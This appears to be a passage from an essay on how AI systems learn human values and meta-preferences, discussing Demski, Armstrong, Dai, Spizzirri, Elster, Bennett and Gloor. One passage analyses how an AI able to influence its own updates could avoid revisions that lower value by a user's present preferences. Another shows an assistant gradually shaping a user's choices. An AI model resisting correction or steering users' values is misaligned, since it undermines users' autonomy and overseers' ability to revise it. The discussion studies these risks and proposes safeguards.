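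In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski acknowledges that people can't comment on infinitely many levels, and therefore considers it critical for the system to carry lessons from one level to another. Otherwise the higher levels would stay so uncertain that the system could hardly learn at the lower ones either. For example, if the student often tells the system that it has mistaken an excuse for a considered opinion, it might learn to suspect excuses in general. It could then suspect them at level 5 without ever having asked her about that level.

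The designers stop teaching the system based on how much it has learned, not which level it has reached. Demski says human philosophical taste isn't perfectly defined, so some uncertainty will always remain. Once the system's uncertainty roughly matches people's own, further feedback adds little that people care about. The system can then continue up the levels by itself, and should judge much as people would have.

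This stopping rule is attractive because it doesn't require the machine to be more precise than people are. But nobody can apply it exactly. To tell whether the two uncertainties match, designers would have to know what it means for people to have one philosophical taste rather than another. Demski concedes that nobody can define this, and relies on a match that is good enough.

Demski hopes a system can learn at every level without needing one more level above them all to do the learning, by having a level that also oversees itself. He compares this to the size of an infinite collection, which stays the same when you add one more item. A commenter replied that any such system must work within formal assumptions that it can't revise. Demski largely accepted this. He compared his aim to a programmable computer, whose fixed hardware puts few limits on the programs it can run. He wants a learning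 system that is less open than that but can still change how it chooses between hypotheses.

The system relies most on the assumption that lessons at one level hold at others. Another commenter doubted that people could give good feedback at high levels, since they often miss considerations there that would be obvious in a concrete case. If so, the system depends even more on applying lessons from the levels where people can judge well to the levels above.

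A system that had seen the student cancel 80% of her guilt at level 2 and 40% at level 3 might infer the rule 0.8 − 0.5c and predict that she will settle at 53.3%, which means studying. But her answers fit another rule equally well, in which she cancels 80% whenever she is cancelling less than half, and 40% whenever she is cancelling more. Her share would then alternate between 80% and 40% forever, and the verdict between videos and study. The system's prediction therefore depends on which kind of rule its designers set it to treat as more likely. A question about level 4 would help if she can answer it reliably, because the first rule gives 60% and the second gives 80%.

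## Whether an early stop fixes values people have not thought through

Whether a system stops at level 2 or solves for a fixed point, it eventually acts on some answer about what a person wants, possibly before she has finished thinking about the question. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI safety, raised this objection with Armstrong in 2019, in comments on a post that preceded the research agenda.

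### The exchange between Dai and Armstrong

Dai was unsure about moral realism, the view that some moral claims are correct whatever anybody thinks of them. If it is true, and only the total amount of happiness matters, Armstrong's AI would still balance happiness against everything else people care about, so only a small fraction of the universe's resources would go to happiness. Dai thought this would be a terrible outcome and didn't want any plan to depend on an assumption about whether moral realism is true.

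He also distrusted letting people's own meta-preferences settle their values, because he thought a lot of people have terrible ones. He would worry less if the person were the philosopher William MacAskill. He concluded that, if there are moral truths, a safe design needs "metaphilosophical paternalism", which presumably means holding people to better ways of reasoning about values than their own. He saw a small hope that philosophers would find a method that most of them recognise as right, as happened in mathematics and science. If they don't find one in time, he wanted global coordination to keep competition to build AI from locking in people's values first.

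For such people, Armstrong proposed giving their ordinary preferences more weight. He also said he would defer to a moral theory if somebody had compelling reasons for it, though he found that unlikely. Dai then asked whether the AI would have to learn philosophy to handle someone like MacAskill, who works out his values by doing philosophy. Armstrong replied that his system would more likely produce something MacAskill could see the point of, even though it didn't fit together as he would like, and that this was the "adequate" part of the process.

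The reply about weights helps people whose preferences are better than their opinions about those preferences. It doesn't help someone whose preferences are bad at every level, and Armstrong admits in his agenda that an evil person would get an evil utility function.

How much we lose by accepting an adequate outcome depends on how value grows with resources. Armstrong expects the future to be so rich, and most values to have such diminishing returns, that nearly all of them can be mostly satisfied. If 1% of the resources is enough to almost satisfy a value, little is lost by giving it only 1%. But total happiness may grow in proportion to resources, and then a 1% share means losing 99% of what was possible. Dai was worried about values like this, and Armstrong's reply works only for values with diminishing returns.

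Another commenter pointed out that Dai's alternative also has to stop somewhere, because at some point people must hand control to a framework or a procedure for reflection that they chose in advance. That seems right, so it is important to know what can still change after the handover.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a podcast interview, Armstrong said that people's wish to go on improving morally left "a large hole" in his agenda. He could cover part of it. Someone who wants to be an anarchist if anarchism makes humanity flourish can change her politics by learning the facts, without changing her values. He also considered a slider that would make people's values gradually less selfish, but it felt like a cheat to him because we would already know who we were going to become. A system that is really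 open to change can't pursue its present goals with full efficiency, because it may later pursue something else.

Armstrong accepted a fixed utility function partly because he expected human preferences to become stable soon anyway, once people can modify their own minds. He thought it better to start with an adequate set of values than to leave the permanent set to chance. This argument depends heavily on his forecast. If people's values would otherwise have kept developing for centuries, fixing the function would stop that development to prevent a random drift that might never have happened.

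### A low cutoff and a freeze

Dai objected to relying on people's present meta-preferences and to making the result permanent. A designer can change either one without the other. For example, a woman of thirty eats meat most days and slightly wishes she cared more about animals. By forty, she has thought about it a great deal and no longer wants meat. An assistant that buys her food could treat her in four ways.

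| | Frozen when she is thirty | Relearns every month |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cutoff (K = 0)** | buys meat for the rest of her life | buys meat until her choices change, then stops |
| **High cutoff (K = 3)** | buys rather less meat, because of her wish, and never changes | buys less meat at thirty and none at forty |

When she is forty, both frozen assistants are wrong. The one with the higher cutoff is closer, but only because her wish at thirty happened to point towards her later view. If she had dismissed the wish at level 2 as sentimental, that assistant would have brought her more meat than the one with a cutoff at level 1. Relearning corrects the assistant at either cutoff, so the freeze causes most of the lock-in.

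A low cutoff can still help fix values people have not thought through, because an assistant that learns only from choices may be learning from its own influence. Suppose a woman eats meat at 80% of her meals, then changes her mind and would now choose it at only 20%. Each month the assistant offers meat as often as she ate it the month before. Because accepting is convenient, she moves only a tenth of the way from what it offers to what she would choose alone. After a year she still eats meat at about 37% of her meals. If she always took what it offered, she would stay at 80%, and the assistant would treat each month's meals as more evidence that she likes meat. Asking whether she is happy with her eating habits could reveal the problem, but an assistant with K = 0 would not use her answer.

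A low cutoff can also exclude a person's preference against having her values fixed. A wish to change her wants if they turn out to be mistaken is a level 1 preference, so a system with K = 0 leaves it out. If she also wants to keep her standards for judging those wants open to revision, that is a level 2 preference, and a system with K = 1 leaves it out too.

Fixing values early is a more serious problem if the AI can influence its own updates. If the user wants to eat meat at thirty, an update that makes the AI stop buying it is a loss by her current preferences, so the AI has a reason to avoid the update. Including her wish to stay open to change may not be enough. If the AI expects the update to lose 5 points by her current preferences and her wish to stay open is worth 2, it still prefers not to update. It would be safer for the designers to guarantee revision with a rule outside the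 synthesis of her preferences, where her other preferences can't outweigh it.

### Closure

Spizzirri also argues that specifying values becomes a trap when the specification stops updating from the process it governs, which he calls "closure". He distinguishes four kinds: the system's parameters stop changing, its objective is fixed, human oversight ends or becomes a formality, or the concepts the system uses to understand values are fixed. He counts a system as closed if its objective and concepts are both fixed, even if its parameters keep changing.

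By this test, the assistant that relearns every month may still be closed, because it updates its information about her but never revises its idea of what a preference is. Spizzirri says such retraining replaces one dead snapshot with "a fresher dead snapshot".

His example of consent shows why this might matter. Suppose developers train an assistant to get consent, by which they mean explicit approval. Later the assistant becomes part of people's lives and wins their trust, and they approve of things they would never have approved of otherwise. The assistant still has their explicit approval, but that approval no longer guarantees that the decision is their own. Asking again next year wouldn't help, because they would say yes again. Questions about meta-preferences could fail in the same way if someone's approval of her own wants came to depend on a trusted assistant's assessment of them.

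Spizzirri's standard is probably too strict for deciding what to build now. He wants specifications that have no gap between updates, but any system has to act on what it has learned so far. His alternative, an AI that forms and revises its values through continual social interaction, is still a research programme. He acknowledges that its values might diverge from human ones or be manipulated, and that the rules people use to monitor it could become closed too. He thinks these risks are manageable because people can observe the AI's development and step in, as they do with children. But adults can do this largely because they are stronger than children and know more, and people may not have those advantages over an advanced AI.

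Spizzirri accepts closed specifications for tools with narrow tasks and outside monitoring. A shopping assistant with a closed specification is a nuisance that its owner can switch off, but a system with a closed specification that ran most of her life would be much harder to escape.

### When every level agrees

Some values survive any amount of questioning about preferences because the person's upbringing shaped both the values and her opinions of them. The political theorist Jon Elster wrote about adaptive preferences, in which people stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox who decides the grapes are sour. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to women who had learned to accept deprivation and unequal treatment.

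A woman whose family taught her to defer to her husband may want him to decide how they spend their money. She may also be glad that she wants this, and think she would be right to feel ashamed of wanting a say. A system would get the same answer from her at K = 0, 1 and 2, and would conclude that it could safely have stopped at K = 0. It might also conclude that her preferences have reached a fixed point. If it asked her how to weigh her preferences, she might defer to her husband on that too.

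In this case, a system that stops early learns everything it would have learned by stopping later. It does fix values that she has not examined independently, but it would also fix them if it went up ten levels.

A designer also can't assume that a preference is bad because it is deferential. A woman who joins a convent at forty, after a career and a marriage, may also want to obey, be glad that she does, and trust her gladness. Her preferences look the same as the wife's at each level, but unlike the wife, she has tried other ways of living. Elster made a related distinction between adapting to one's circumstances without noticing and deliberately shaping one's wants to fit them.

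A value-learning system would therefore need to know which alternatives a person has actually had. It could ask the wife whether she would still want her husband to decide if her sister managed her own money and was happy. She may well say yes, because she has never seen such a case. Nussbaum responded by judging people's situations by a list of capabilities that everybody should have, whatever they say they want. That avoids the problem of adaptation, but it shares a drawback with Dai's paternalism, because somebody else must write the list.

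### When the higher level is worse

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, examines a case in which a person's feelings are better than the principles he uses to judge them. Huck, the boy in Mark Twain's novel, is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. As Jim gets close to freedom, Huck's conscience torments him because he believes he is robbing Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has, and Huck feels sick. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, Huck says the man is white, and despises himself for being too weak to do what he thinks is right.

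Huck's sympathy for Jim and his belief that he should turn Jim in are both level 0 preferences, because they are about what to do. His contempt for his own sympathy is at level 1. Suppose the sympathy has weight 6 and the belief has weight 4, and the contempt takes 3 from the sympathy. A system with K = 0 would help Jim, by 6 to 4. A system with K = 1 would turn him in, by 4 to 3. It would still turn him in with a second meta-level, because Huck never questions the morality he grew up with.

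Bennett points out that all the reasons in Huck's mind support his conscience. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975), a reply in the same journal, argues that on this reading sympathy's victory may be good, but it is also a victory of irrationality over reason. If so, a designer who trusted level 0 here would just be lucky. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues instead that Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself and responds to that, though he couldn't state it as a reason. On her reading, Huck's feelings contain knowledge that his principles lack, and a system that let his principles overrule his feelings would lose that knowledge.

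Bennett's other cases don't favour stopping early. Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, felt some sympathy too, and Bennett quotes him praising SS officers for committing mass murder while remaining "decent fellows". He followed his principles anyway, and the conflict seems to have made him physically ill. A system that learned from his conduct alone would already have learned to kill. Bennett also describes a case where sympathy conflicts with a good principle. A sick child screams and clings to his mother as she tries to hand him to the doctor. Out of sympathy she wants to keep hold of him, but she would be wrong to do so.

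So a designer can't count on the lower level being kinder or the higher level being wiser. Stopping at level 0 is better in Huck's case, going on is better in the case of a smoker who wants to quit, and the choice makes no difference in Himmler's.

### Going on for too long

Reflection can also leave people with values they would not now recognise as their own. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong imagined wanting to be more compassionate, becoming so, and then wanting to be more compassionate still. Eventually his imagined self valued insects as much as humans, then rocks as much as humans, and then removed the humans because of the damage they can do to mountains.

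Steiner compares the same danger to water running downhill. The water may collect in a nearby lake, which stands for a person with somewhat updated and more consistent preferences, or it may run out to the ocean, where many different people would end up with no trace of where they began. He adds that people sometimes change in jumps, which makes it hard to say how far someone has moved.

Armstrong thinks a search for agreement between all the levels pushes people towards flat or very simple preferences, because these reach agreement easily. Someone with completely flat preferences doesn't care what happens, so they have nothing to be inconsistent about. A process that rewards consistency can therefore succeed by discarding most of what a person cares about. He takes it as a warning sign if many different minds end up with similar values, because the process must have thrown away the details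 of each.

A moral realist would draw the opposite conclusion from that evidence, since people who were all discovering the same truth would also converge. Convergence alone can't settle the matter, and Dai and Armstrong could disagree about whether the same result was good.

Armstrong's remedy is to tie every idealised self to the original one. A simple model shows what this does. Suppose each round of idealising moves a person's values one step further from where she started. After each round, the system averages the new position with the original, giving the original a share a. The distance then settles at

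(1 − a) / a

steps. With a share of 50% she never gets more than one step away, and with 10% she never gets more than nine. Without the tie, there is no limit. But the tie holds back good changes as firmly as bad ones. A slave-owner with a share of 50% would also end up at most one step from where he began.

A low cutoff limits this kind of drift because it allows only a few rounds of idealising, but it doesn't limit drift over time in a system that keeps relearning what people want. Armstrong said that enough pressure could turn him into a Nazi, and that he wouldn't want to endorse that future self's preferences now. Freezing the learned values protects against this, which is the best argument for doing it.

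### Conservative and open-minded reflection

Lukas Gloor, who writes about ethics without moral realism, asks when a person should stop reflecting. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, he describes strategies that range from conservative, where people guard the convictions they have, to open-minded, where they try to learn as much as possible and put off forming convictions. He thinks both extremes are a bad idea for almost everybody.

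Open-minded people can't avoid judgement calls by waiting. Gloor imagines someone reflecting for years in comfortable surroundings, with a superintelligent adviser and simulated experiments. She still has to decide whom to talk to, in what order to hear the arguments, and whether to trust a version of herself with an altered mind. If she is competent to decide these unfamiliar questions, it is hard to see why she shouldn't settle some moral questions now, since she knows them much better. She also has to become more conservative about changing her views towards the end, or she won't reach a result.

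The process can also go wrong. She might be persuaded by arguments that exploit how people's minds work, or lose centuries to simulated pleasure. An adviser meant to be neutral might steer her without anyone intending it. Even if she avoids all this, different runs of the reflection might leave her with different values. Gloor would then say that her values are under-defined, so there is no single answer for her to find.

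He compares morality to athletic fitness. A marathon runner can know that sprinters are fit in another way and still want a marathon runner's fitness. Going back to an open mind would mean giving up something she cares about. Someone who can't yet see the alternatives clearly has much more reason to keep looking.

This suggests that a value-learning system should freeze some people's values and keep others' open, and that it could do both for one person in different areas. But the deferential wife would look as settled and content to the system as the runner. Gloor's advice depends on whether a person has seen her options clearly, and she can be wrongly confident that she has. His position also assumes that moral realism is probably false. Dai is unsure about that, so he has more reason to keep the question open.

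### Three remedies

Designers could have the system ask people again later, to catch changes of mind like that of the woman who gave up meat. This works best after something has widened a person's experience, such as a new job or a move abroad, because people asked on a fixed date may only repeat their old answer. But the system itself may have caused the change. To test this, designers could withhold its advice from a randomly chosen group for some months and compare how that group's values develop with how everyone else's do. A difference would show that the system had influenced people's values, but not which group had ended up with better ones.

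Armstrong was willing to average a person's present preferences with her reasonable future ones, if someone could define "reasonable". He thought the definition must depend at least partly on what she values now. Averaging therefore also limits how far she can move from her current values, with the same advantages and drawbacks as other methods that do this.

A second remedy is to give higher levels a low weight instead of none. In Huck's case, counting his contempt at half strength would leave his sympathy at 4.5 against 4, and Jim would go free. A low weight also keeps the preference on record, so designers can check whether people's opinions at thirty about their own wants predict what they want at forty. If they do, the designers can raise the weight, which they couldn't do in a frozen system.

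The third is to prefer decisions that people can undo. Suppose a man asks his assistant to throw out his late mother's letters. Throwing them out is worth 3 points to him now, and storing them at his sister's house is worth 2.5. If he later wanted them and they were gone, he would lose 20 points. Storing them is better if the chance that he will want them later is more than 2.5%, since 20 × 0.025 = 0.5, the difference in value between the two options now. The assistant needs only a rough idea of how likely he is to change his mind and how much it would then matter, not how many levels of preference he has or what he would conclude after more thought.

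Of the three, keeping choices reversible does the most to limit harm from an early stop, because it helps even when the system has misjudged the person completely. But keeping every option open would mean never finishing anything, and some choices can't be reversed. A couple can't undo having a child, for example, and if they wait until they are certain, they may wait too long.

Preferring reversible choices is hardest where people have adapted to their situation. If the deferential wife asks her assistant to move her savings into her husband's account, the reversible choice is to leave the money in her name, in case she ever wants a say in how they spend it. But she has asked for the transfer, and her preferences at every level support it.
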